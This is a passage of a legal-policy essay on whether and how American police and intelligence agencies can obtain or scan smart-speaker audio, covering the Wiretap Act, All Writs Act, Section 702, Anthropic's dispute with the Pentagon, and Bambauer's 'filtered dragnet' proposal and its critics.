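Judge Berzon wrote *In the Matter of the Application of the United States* (2003) for two of the three judges who heard the case at the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. The Wiretap Act lets a judge order a communication service, "landlord, custodian or other person" to give police the technical help they need, with payment for reasonable expenses. The company argued that it was not a communication service because another firm ran the phone network. Berzon disagreed because the company sold its customers such a service, even if it relied on someone else's network. The company also argued that "other person" covered only those whose own facilities were being used to further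 a crime. Berzon replied that police may tap a phone line or bug a flat where people merely talk about a crime. She took "other person" to mean anyone who serves the target and is uniquely placed to help with the interception, which included the company.

The company still won, because the Act requires such help to cause "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service. While the FBI was listening, the information and roadside buttons did not work. Pressing the emergency button or setting off an airbag only sent a tone over the line already open to the FBI. Agents might not have heard it, because the minimization rule required them to stop listening at times. Berzon held that police cannot completely shut down a service to eavesdrop.

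Judge Richard Tallman, dissenting, argued that "minimum" means the least interference possible, even if that is a lot. The company had used the only method available, and there was no evidence that anyone in the car had tried to call for help. Berzon replied that a carpenter told to do a routine repair "with a minimum of expense" could not spend a million dollars just because no cheaper method existed. Her reading is closer to how people use the phrase, and it makes sense for a service that people buy partly for emergencies.

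The ruling gives little protection to owners of a device that can listen while working normally. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Auto communications systems permit secret eavesdropping* (2003) relayed a *New York Times* report that the ruling left the door "wide open" to this kind of wiretapping. A smart speaker could probably send audio to the police while still setting timers and playing music. If so, the company could not rely on the argument that decided the case.

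Amazon would also struggle to show that it had no duty to help. Berzon distinguished the car company from businesses that only use an intercom to serve customers, such as drive-through restaurants. Asking Alexa just for the weather is a little like using such an intercom, but Alexa also carries calls between people. In any case, Amazon serves the household and controls the software, so it seems to be an "other person". The decision binds federal courts in the western states where Amazon, Apple and Google have their headquarters, though the FBI could apply to a court elsewhere.

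### Listening through Alexa Drop In

Consumers can already listen remotely through some smart speakers. Amazon's Drop In, which families use as an intercom, lets people talk or listen through a linked Alexa device without anyone at the other end having to answer.

On 9 November 2026, the Washington Court of Appeals upheld a five-year domestic violence protection order against a man who allegedly used Drop In to connect to a device in his former wife's home. Tech Times UK's *Ex-Husband Allegedly Used Amazon Alexa to Spy on Former Wife* (2026) dates the alleged connection to November 2021, two months after a court ordered him not to contact her. He also allegedly tracked her credit-card purchases, got into her email account and followed her car. The judgment does not establish what he heard through the device or how he still had access to it.

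The case was about stalking, so it did not decide anything about police powers. But it would make it harder for Amazon to tell a judge that its speakers cannot be used for live listening. An Echo normally signals a Drop In connection with a light and a sound, so police would need the company to turn those signals off to listen secretly.

The Wiretap Act requires the help needed to intercept "unobtrusively", and the government could argue that this includes hiding the light. The company could cite a footnote in Berzon's opinion, which explains that the Act did not oblige the car company to redesign its system for surveillance. Congress has imposed design duties of that kind on telecommunications carriers under a separate law. The government has the better case if a hidden setting already turns off the light, but the company does if engineers would have to write new software.

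### Apple and the All Writs Act

When no specific law authorizes the order it wants, the government may turn to the All Writs Act of 1789. The Act lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to their work, as long as these are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The job took little effort and did not disrupt the company's operations, but the Court warned that judges may not impose unreasonable burdens.

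The government tested the limits of that ruling after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had one attacker's iPhone but not its passcode, and it wanted Apple to write software that would remove the phone's protections against repeated guesses. According to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a federal court ordered Apple to help on 16 February 2016, the day the government asked. HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case* reproduces the government's filing, which cited a 2015 order for technical help in recording all electronic communications to and from a particular phone, though that recording was consensual, unlike a secret bug.

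Thirteen days later, Magistrate Judge Orenstein (2016) in New York reached the opposite result over another iPhone. In *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*, he held that the government had not shown that the All Writs Act allowed the order it wanted. ZwillGen's *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016) explains that he thought it contrary to "the usages and principles of law" to make Apple work for the government against its will. The request he refused was smaller than the one in California, because Apple already had a way to bypass the passcode on the New York phone.

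In both cases the government got into the phone without Apple's help and dropped its demand, so no appeals court settled the disagreement.

In some respects, a company ordered to turn a speaker into a bug would have a stronger case than Apple did. The government already had both iPhones, whereas the speaker would still be in use in someone's home. Berzon also wrote that the Wiretap Act has its own detailed rules for such orders and leaves "no gap to fill". If other courts agree, the government could not use the All Writs Act to avoid the limit on interference or to require companies to redesign products.

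The company's argument about burden is less likely to last. Writing and testing the software for the first order might take a team of engineers several weeks. If the company kept it, using it on the next suspect's speaker might take a few minutes, and a judge applying *New York Telephone* could reasonably call that a minimal effort.

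## Access without a warrant

Police need a judge's approval to make a company search its recordings or switch on a microphone. They may not need it if the company reports a crime on its own initiative, a resident agrees to share recordings, or a broker sells them the data. Intelligence agencies can also collect some conversations under a programme in which no judge approves individual targets.

### Crimes that a company finds by itself

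Under the private-search rule, if a company searches its own servers for its own reasons and reports what it found, police may repeat that search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. In *Jacobsen*, for example, courier staff had already opened a parcel of white powder, so agents could look inside it without a warrant.

Courts have tested the rule on automated scans for images of child sexual abuse. Google reduces each known image to a short string of characters, called a hash, and looks for files with the same hash. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington, explains that no law requires the scan, but a company that discovers such an image must report it. Google has an employee check some matches before reporting them, and reports others without anyone looking.

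The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit organisation that passes them to police. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and an analyst at the centre then opened the email and all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, held that the centre was part of the government or acting for it. Opening the email went beyond AOL's search, because it could have revealed private correspondence that the software had not examined.

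Courts disagree about whether police may open a matched file without a warrant when no employee has viewed it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that an agent who did so violated the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit reasoned that Google's program had only compared hashes, so police learned more by looking at the picture. The Fourth Circuit agrees. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits treat the match itself as a private search that police may repeat, according to *CA11*, a blog post about the Eleventh Circuit's July 2026 ruling.

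In January 2026, Wisconsin's supreme court also sided with the police in a case about a file that Snapchat's software had flagged, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026). The defendant asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case. In June, the state urged the Court to refuse, according to Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026).

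Rulings in favour of the police depend on how exact a hash match is. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit thought it virtually certain that the matched files were images a Google employee had seen before. EPIC, an American privacy group that filed a brief in the case, objects on its page *United States v. Miller* that neither Google nor the government had produced the algorithm.

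A scream detector is far less certain than a hash match. In the earlier example, 69% of its hits were mistakes, and even a correct hit does not reveal what anyone said. Police who played the clip would learn far more than the hit revealed, so they would probably need a warrant even in the circuits that let police open hash-matched files without one. If an employee had already listened to the whole clip, police could probably listen to it without a warrant too.

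The company must also be acting for itself, not for the government. In February 2026, Wisconsin's supreme court held that Google was a private actor when it scanned a user's account. Courthouse News reports that whether a company counts as a private actor depends on how much the government took part. If detectives asked Amazon to scan recordings for screams, the scan would count as a government search.

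The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search if the government strongly encourages it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed railways to give their crews certain drug tests but did not require them to. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment to the tests, because the government had removed the legal obstacles and made clear that it wanted the results. A law inviting companies to scan home recordings for violence might bring those scans under the amendment too.

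If the Stored Communications Act covers requests to an assistant, it also limits what a provider can give police. One exception lets a provider disclose content that appears to concern a crime if the provider came across it inadvertently. A scan designed to find crimes would not meet that condition, so Amazon could not use this exception to report the hits.

Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Amazon employees correcting transcripts of voice recordings had heard what they believed was a sexual assault. Some staff said that when they asked for guidance on such recordings, Amazon told them it was not the company's job to interfere. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings.

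### Emergencies

The Act also lets a provider give content to the government if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and that the disclosure cannot wait. For example, if police think a kidnapper is holding a child in a particular flat, Amazon could hand over that evening's recordings from there without waiting for a warrant.

Amazon has used this power at Ring, its home-camera company, whose devices record sound as well as video. In July 2022, Amazon told Senator Ed Markey that Ring had given recordings to police 11 times that year in response to emergency requests, without a warrant or the owner's consent. Amazon staff decided whether each emergency was real, based on what the police told them.

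The exception covers only communications that relate to the emergency. If police asked Amazon to search every account for the missing child's name, the company could release a clip in which someone threatened her, but not thousands of clips about other children with the same name. The exception also stops applying once the emergency has passed, so a killing three weeks ago would not qualify unless someone else is in danger.

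The Fourth Amendment's emergency exception would usually cover the same requests. But a company's good faith does not by itself make a request constitutional, because the police also need reasonable grounds to think they cannot wait for a judge.

Emergency disclosures receive little oversight afterwards. Investigators who begin an emergency wiretap must apply for a court order within 48 hours, but the Stored Communications Act has no equivalent rule. The Attorney General must report to Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received data from through emergency disclosures. That count excludes disclosures to local police.

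Impostors can also exploit companies' need to answer emergency requests quickly. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers posing as police had used forged emergency requests to obtain customers' addresses and phone numbers from Apple and Meta. If a forged request obtained recordings from someone's bedroom, it could do far more damage.

### Asking residents to share

Police do not need a warrant if someone with authority over the recordings freely agrees to release them. Under *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), police do not have to tell that person about the right to refuse. The agreement covers only what a reasonable person would understand it to cover, so a woman who agrees to share recordings from Tuesday night has not agreed to share a year of them.

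A person who consents to a phone search can expose much of what they have said to an AI assistant. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which a suspect gave police his phone's passcode and agreed to a search. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windscreens. A phone with the Alexa app could hold similar evidence.

Police can also ask a whole neighbourhood for recordings. Until January 2024, they could do this by posting requests in Ring's Neighbors app. Ring then withdrew the feature, but in 2025 it introduced a similar one with Axon, which makes police equipment and software. Owners near the scene can share a recording or ignore the request. If a post reaches 2,000 households and 5% share a recording, police get recordings from 100 homes without having to persuade a judge that any of the recordings contains evidence.

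A company could also rely on consent to run a scan. Ring's Search Party feature, also launched in 2025, looks for lost dogs in footage from nearby outdoor cameras. Ring turned it on by default, but an owner whose camera finds a match decides whether to share the footage. Amazon could ask speaker owners near a shooting whether it may check ten minutes of their audio for gunshots. The shooter would presumably decline, but that might not matter much, because most useful recordings would come from neighbours. The scan would be easier to defend if owners had to opt in.

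The owner's consent is harder to rely on when other people live in the house. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the Supreme Court held that one resident can let police search shared areas while another is absent. Under *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), a resident who is at the door and objects can stop the search. But under *Fernandez v. California* (2014), police who lawfully arrest the objector may return and ask the other resident for consent.

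Those cases concern houses, where an occupant can object at the door, but people recorded through someone else's cloud account have no similar chance to object. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider rely on the consent of the subscriber of a remote computing service, so the account holder could probably release all of the household's recordings. A woman whose husband attacked her in front of the speaker may want this. But a husband who controls the account could also release her conversations with a friend, or his teenage son's conversations.

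A company's terms of service are a poor substitute for real consent. In *Maher*, the Second Circuit held that Google's terms did not end a user's Fourth Amendment protection, but it admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith (Techdirt, *2nd Circuit Appeals Court Says Gmail Terms Of Service Don’t Negate 4th*). In March 2026, the Fourth Circuit likewise rejected a ruling that a man had no expectation of privacy in the files on his Google Drive. Judge Thacker wrote that the case was about whether the Fourth Amendment applies "with equal force in the digital world". Both rulings would make it harder for a prosecutor to rely on Amazon's warning about staff review.

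### Buying data

Police can sometimes buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Data brokers collect information from phone apps and other sources and resell it. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that one broker, Fog Data Science, sold police departments a tool for searching the movements of phones, sometimes for as little as $7,500 a year. Officers could use it to see which devices had been at a crime scene, much as they could with a geofence warrant.

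Government lawyers have argued that buying data differs from demanding it because the seller gives it up voluntarily. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data it bought.

*Chatrie* makes that position harder to defend but did not decide the question, because nobody in that case had bought the data. A defence lawyer could argue that if people keep a protected interest in records of their movements, a payment to someone else cannot remove it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Stoner v. California* (1964), when it held that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room.

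The government could answer that any business could buy the same records and that the phone's owner agreed to terms allowing the sale. *Chatrie*'s majority gave little weight to a similar argument about Google's consent screen. But Gorsuch's property reasoning relied partly on Google's promise to protect the data, and an app maker that openly sells its users' locations makes no such promise. So courts might protect data that a company sold in breach of its own policy and let the police buy the rest. Congress has considered bills to close what campaigners call the data-broker loophole.

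Recordings are harder to buy than location data because a provider covered by the Stored Communications Act cannot legally give the content of communications to a broker unless there is consent or another exception applies. No public report describes American police buying voice-assistant recordings.

However, the Act lets providers give account records to private buyers, who may then sell them to the government. If a log showing that someone asked for the bedroom light at 3.18 a.m. counts as an account record, police might obtain it that way. Wearable recorders and phone apps with microphone access pose a greater risk, particularly if their makers are small companies whose only valuable asset is their archive. If the Act does not cover such a company, its privacy policy and state law may be the main obstacles to a sale.

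### Foreign intelligence and Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the programme's rules once a year but does not approve each target. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025.

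An agency may not target an American under Section 702. But if a target in Lyon calls his sister in Ohio, the agency may collect both sides of the conversation. McKinney (2026) says in the EFF article *Victory! 702 has Expired!* that the programme routinely collects Americans' messages and calls. These could include calls made through a smart speaker. The agency could perhaps also collect a target's own requests to a voice assistant.

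The FBI can then search the collected material, without a warrant, for information about a particular American. It counted 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The government's report describes the rise from 2024 to 2025 as slight, though it was about a third.

In 2024, Congress barred the FBI from searching the collected messages solely to find evidence of a crime, with exceptions such as threats to life. Late that year, a trial judge held in *Hasbajrami* that the FBI should have had a warrant to search the messages for information about the defendant, but she did not exclude the evidence. A detective investigating an ordinary murder is therefore unlikely to get evidence this way, though a terrorism investigator might.

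The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues because the court approved the programme for a year in March, and that approval is still in force. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that providers must still comply. The Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

In November, the heads of the intelligence services and the Attorney General asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would put lives at risk. EFF and more than 25 other groups opposed adding it to the annual defence bill at the last stage, and asked Congress to require a warrant to search Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that negotiators had settled neither point by 18 November. Even if Congress adopted the warrant requirement, agencies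 could still search a foreigner's recordings without one.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Few laws restrict the software the government may use to analyse data it lawfully holds. In 2026, one supplier tried to keep such a restriction in its contract.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon's terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

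In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. He pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence.

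Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and called such surveillance illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations it could carry out. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, later called this "a private veto over lawful operations". The objection has some merit, because voters can replace a president but not a company's executives.

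The two sides seem to have meant different things by mass surveillance. If an agency bought the location records of a million Americans and asked a model to list everyone who visited a certain clinic, that would be almost exactly the danger Amodei's statement describes. Yet a contract for "all lawful uses" would permit it if the purchase and the analysis were legal, which *Chatrie* has made less certain. Two civil liberties groups filed a brief on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

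On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. According to an April appeals court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the designation came about because Anthropic refused to authorise the two uses in its contract.

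Anthropic challenged the government in two courts and got opposite results. In August, the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that the judge did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers use its technology are protected speech.

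In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute was aimed at sabotage, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November.

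Even before the dispute, the restriction was weak protection for the people whose data the Pentagon might analyse. The California court found that the restriction was purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or block a forbidden use, so a breach might never have been discovered. The people under surveillance were not parties to the contract and probably had no right to enforce it.

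The Pentagon could also use other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised the same concerns. By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). EFF supported Anthropic in court, but it argues that people's exposure to surveillance should not depend on private negotiations between a company and the military. It wants Congress to legislate.

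A supplier would have even less control over a police department that wanted to search home recordings. A department that had lawfully obtained the audio could transcribe it on its own computers with open-source software such as Whisper, without any company's permission.

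## Weighing solved crimes against civil liberties

American police leave many serious crimes unsolved. According to FBI figures, they cleared roughly half of murders in 2021 and about 60% in 2024, usually by arresting someone. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* gives a clearance rate of 42% for all violent crime in about 2020, and less than 15% for property crime. Those rates cover only reported crimes, and victims report about half of violent crimes. Jane Bambauer, the law professor who wrote the article, estimates that prosecutors bring charges for fewer than one in five violent crimes.

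### What scanning could add

Catching more offenders would probably prevent crime as well as punish it. Criminologists consistently find that people commit fewer crimes when they are more likely to be caught, while longer sentences seem to have little effect or even make reoffending more likely. Governments have often relied on long sentences anyway, because it is cheaper to punish a few people harshly than to catch many.

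Some of the best evidence comes from Denmark, where Anker, Doleac and Landersø studied a large expansion of the police DNA database. Adding offenders to the database cut their reoffending over the following year by up to 42%. These offenders were also more likely to find work or enrol in education. The researchers estimated that a 1% rise in the chance of detection reduced crime by more than 2%.

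Those offenders knew that the police had their DNA. A scan of home recordings would deter people only if they knew about it, and then they could unplug the speaker. A scan would also solve few crimes at present. Suppose police clear 42 of 100 reported attacks in homes. An ordinary smart speaker has a 2% chance of recording part of a five-minute attack. Even if every home had one and every such recording identified the attacker, a scan would solve only about one of the other 58 cases. It could solve far more if the devices recorded all day.

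The most sympathetic cases for searching this audio are crimes at home with no other witness, such as a man beating his partner after the children are asleep. Bambauer suggests that Alexa could in theory detect the sounds of domestic violence or a home invasion and alert the authorities. That might save someone who cannot reach a phone. Recordings can also spare victims and neighbours from testifying against someone who may retaliate.

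If police find a body or a victim calls them, they already know which household to investigate and can demand its recordings, as detectives did after Angie White's murder in Swansea. An AI scan of voice-assistant audio adds most when nobody has reported anything. In that situation, it could also override a victim's decision not to call the police, which she may have made because she fears what her partner will do after the officers leave.

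Recordings might also clear innocent people. Bambauer cites a 1996 study in which DNA testing cleared more than a quarter of sexual assault suspects. A voice command could show that a suspect was at home across town during an attack. However, suspects usually know which smart speaker might help them, so they need only one account's recordings. A scan of everybody's audio would clear a suspect mainly by pointing to someone else, which helps only if the match to that person is right.

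### Bambauer's bargain

Bambauer argues for automated searches in the form of a filtered dragnet, which must meet three conditions. Police must start with a crime, not a person, and look for whoever committed it. The system must reveal nothing about anyone until a match is highly likely, with probable cause as the minimum. Even then, it must withhold details unlikely to matter to the investigation.

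Bambauer argued in *Other People's Papers* that filtering lets police see more relevant information and less irrelevant information. If so, solving more crimes does not always require giving up privacy. Ordinary detective work also intrudes on innocent people, through questioning, house searches and mistaken tips.

The main example in Bambauer's *Geofence Warrants Are the Future (and That's a Good Thing)* is the *Chatrie* robbery, although that search was not a filtered dragnet because police saw the movements of 18 innocent phone users. Before asking Google for anything, the detective pursued two false leads, one from a woman who accused her former boyfriend and one from a bank employee who pointed to someone with a car like the robber's. Bambauer suspects that the two people implicated suffered more than the 18 phone users, whose movements police saw for an hour or two without names attached.

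That is plausible, but she slightly understates how much the geofence revealed to police. She writes that police never identified any of the 18 innocent people, but Google gave police the names behind Chatrie's account and two of theirs.

Bambauer expects a machine's mistakes to be easier to correct than a lying informant's. Police investigated Michael Usry, a New Orleans film-maker, because his father's DNA partly matched a sample from a murder scene. They cleared him when his own DNA did not match. Someone wrongly identified by facial recognition may likewise have phone records showing they were in another state. But somebody has to check those records before the arrest, and in Randal Reid's case nobody did until he had spent days in jail.

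Bambauer worries most that filtered dragnets would work too well. American criminal law covers a great deal of minor conduct, punishments are harsh, and police have wide discretion over whom to pursue. In *Atwater v. Lago Vista* (2001), for example, the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of a mother for a seat-belt offence. People tolerate such laws partly because police rarely catch those who break them. If police could use machines to catch nearly everyone, officials could prosecute almost anybody and would choose whom to spare. Bambauer gives examples that would alarm both left and right: location searches for women who have had illegal abortions, and data searches for unlicensed people who cross a state line to buy guns.

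She therefore proposes that courts accept filtered dragnets but, in exchange, let the state imprison people only for seriously harmful conduct and require the sentence to fit the crime. Sentences for many offences, including some violent ones, could fall to weeks or days if police caught most offenders. Police would also have to use the tool evenly, so they could not scan for robberies near wealthy schools while ignoring similar robberies near poor ones.

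Bambauer thinks the changes must happen together. If legislators cut sentences first, crime might rise and voters would punish them. If police got the technology first, they could use it to enforce bad laws. She wants the Supreme Court to impose the whole bargain through the ban on unreasonable searches and seizures, a plan she calls ambitious, "almost embarrassingly so".

A judge can approve a scan in an afternoon, but rewriting criminal law could take decades. *Chatrie* gave people more privacy but did not shorten sentences or narrow the criminal law. People who support scanning because of Bambauer's bargain need to explain what happens if those reforms never come.

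### Whether speech can pass her test

DNA suits her conditions unusually well. A full profile either matches the crime-scene sample or does not. Scientists can estimate how often a stranger would match by chance, and a second test can confirm the result. A spoken threat has no such fixed meaning, even when the transcript is accurate.

A broad scan would not meet the confidence condition. In the earlier example of 100 million clips, only about one hit in 1,100 was real, which is far short of probable cause. The company could raise the detector's threshold to reduce false hits, but the detector would then miss more crimes.

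The more carefully police check a doubtful hit to avoid a false accusation, the more private conversation they may need to hear. A laboratory can confirm a DNA match by testing another sample, but to find out whether a threat was a joke, someone has to hear what the family said before and after it. That is the kind of irrelevant detail the system is supposed to withhold.

A search for gunshots near a known shooting does better, because the sound is more distinctive and there are few clips. But it would mostly find innocent neighbours' smart speakers. Bambauer's test requires the result to identify the offender and nobody else. She says a DNA search that reveals an offender's relatives fails for this reason. A search that reveals witnesses should fail too. The search may still be sensible, but it needs a different justification.

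Bambauer's rule about even use adds to the difficulty. It would require police to search the data of everyone who could have committed the crime, so that they cannot single out one group. That works for DNA because adding people to the database produces few false matches, but adding households to an audio scan produces more false matches from sounds such as murders on television and playful screams. Police could still limit a gunshot search to the area around the crime, but a search for a victim's name or a threat has no such boundary.

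A search for an odd phrase already tied to the offender, such as the ChatGPT prompt about Sherlock Holmes, comes closest to passing. One match might identify the offender, and police would not need to hear anything else. Such cases are probably rare, and Bambauer's view of homes calls for caution even then. Although she defends geofence warrants, she accepts that detecting movement inside a house is much closer to a search than seeing someone in public.

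### What people might stop saying

Scanning could also affect people whom it never flags. Richards argues in *The Dangers of Surveillance* (2013) that people who fear being watched may avoid new, controversial or unusual ideas. The danger is greatest when they are forming their views by reading, thinking and talking to others, much of which happens at home.

Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, measured the effect by comparing monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013. Views fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, and a rising trend became a falling one. The Boston Marathon bombing had happened two months before the disclosures, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal after a burst of interest.

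Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners. They had people rate how likely each search term was to get someone into trouble with the American government. After the disclosures, searches for the riskier terms fell relative to the others, by only a few per cent. The two studies measured different things, so their results do not conflict. Together they suggest that some people avoid sensitive subjects, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

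Surveys produce larger figures. In Penney's later survey of more than 1,200 American internet users, 62% said government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online. People often predict their own behaviour badly, so the measured changes deserve more weight. More recently, Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, who described censoring themselves and becoming warier of meeting others. Interviews can capture that kind of harm to political association better than page views, but both countries are more repressive than the United States.

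None of these studies measured conversation near a smart speaker. Families might react less than Wikipedia readers did, because they forget the device is there, or more, because they expect to speak freely at home. A company could get some evidence by checking whether customers deleted recordings or unplugged their speakers after news of a scan.

Bambauer replies that people mainly fear the laws that surveillance is used to enforce. In surveys, people consider a dog that sniffs for bombs less intrusive than one that sniffs for drugs, though the experience is the same. She thinks the anxiety would probably fade if police could use a scan only for crimes such as murder and rape, and almost never accused the wrong person. That may be right for most people, but it is less reassuring for someone hiding an affair or a journalist protecting a source, because a person may listen to audio that the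 scan flagged by mistake.

If the anxiety about scans does fade, the public could end up with less legal protection from them, because courts ask what privacy society accepts as reasonable. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that people get used to small intrusions, and that the law then treats the new level of surveillance as normal. A study that found no chilling effect after ten years of scanning would therefore be hard to interpret as good news.

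### From murder to unbrushed teeth

*Imagining Perfect Surveillance* (Re, 2016) tells a fictional story about how such a system might spread. In a 2031 speech, a programmer describes "the Watcher", a machine launched in 2026 that can identify who committed almost any crime. At first it looks only for terrorism and violent felonies such as murder and rape. A week later, some fraudsters escape abroad with people's retirement savings, and the public asks why the machine did not stop them. Legislators then extend it to all felonies that carry at least ten years in prison.

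Next, people accused of minor offences ask to have the Watcher clear them, and refusing seems unfair. Soon it is handling thousands of requests about small crimes, and before long it reports almost all such crimes. This is uncomfortable for supporters of scanning, because helping the innocent is one of their best arguments.

Re's story also challenges Bambauer's bargain. In the story, crime falls and some offences disappear, but most penalties stay about as harsh as before, although many people expect harsh laws to disappear once the children of the powerful start getting caught. The machine publishes offenders' names, and the stigma makes it hard for them to campaign against the laws they broke. Rich offenders ask prosecutors for mercy, and a television programme invites viewers to vote on whom to arrest.

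Legislators then find new uses for a machine that can see everything, and some propose making it a crime not to brush one's teeth twice a day. They also rewrite older offences because the Watcher is poor at judging intent. Audio software has the same weakness. Legislators frustrated that the software could not tell threats from jokes might try to ban the words themselves, though the First Amendment would prevent much of that. In the story, the Supreme Court eventually limits the Watcher to laws that serve a substantial public interest.

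The Watcher does not exist in the real 2026, and a story cannot show how likely any of these events are. In the story, fewer than 1% of the machine's accusations are wrong, an accuracy no current detector could approach in a broad scan of home audio. The essay is useful because each extension seems reasonable when it happens.

Wiretapping shows that investigators may use a power mostly for crimes other than the murders people cite to defend it. Congress limited wiretaps to listed crimes, but far more applications concern drugs than homicide or assault. Drug trafficking can be very serious, so this doesn't prove that wiretaps have spread to trivial cases.

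States that regulate searches for an offender's relatives in DNA databases have kept them limited to serious crimes such as murder and rape. Baltimore similarly kept 45 days of footage from its aerial surveillance programme and let police consult it only after certain serious crimes. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit ruled against the programme despite these limits, because the stored footage would have let police track people's movements.

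### Searching for loyalties

A program that uses a language model to find talk of a murder can also find talk of a protest if the company just changes the model's instructions. This makes political misuse easier than with a gunshot detector, which would need new software to recognise anything else.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that a government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution. No one could have sorted through so much speech in the past, but AI could transcribe it and work out the attitudes and loyalties of many or most citizens. He supports new laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

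His example concerns people talking on a street corner, so it does not show that the government could lawfully do the same with home recordings. *Chatrie*, decided five months after the essay, protected some records of where people go in public, so a court might now be more willing to object to a permanent record of what they say there.

The danger exists even if no one breaks the law. The ACLU and CDT warn in their brief supporting Anthropic that AI analysis of the government's huge datasets can chill speech and help officials single out people in discriminatory ways. American intelligence agencies have also considered using lawful but embarrassing information against people whose views they opposed. Bambauer cites a National Security Agency plan to expose the pornography habits of Muslim radicals who criticised the United States.

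She answers that a filtered dragnet prevents this, because police cannot look up an enemy and read whatever they like. That would be a real improvement over an open archive, but officials still choose which crimes to search for. Bambauer concedes that they could examine footage of violence at Black Lives Matter protests and ignore similar violence at rallies for Donald Trump. They could do the same with audio by searching for talk of blocking a road before one march and not before another.

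Ferguson (2022) argues in *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* that police technology should be judged on the assumption that a tyrant may one day control it. A scan of home audio does badly by that standard because its safeguards are largely settings that the people in charge can change. Bambauer thinks the test treats surveillance itself as tyranny and so rejects tools that could protect people. They disagree partly about how much to trust future governments, and testing a detector cannot settle that question.

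### Who bears the errors

The software would probably make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Suppose one group supplies 10% of the recordings, and the software wrongly flags 0.3% of that group's innocent clips but only 0.1% of everyone else's. The group would then account for a quarter of the false alarms. The cause might be an accent that the speech recogniser handles badly.

Bambauer suggests setting a system's thresholds so that innocent people in each group face the same risk. To do this with audio, the company would have to know each speaker's group. It might have to label households by accent or ethnicity, which would create a sensitive new database.

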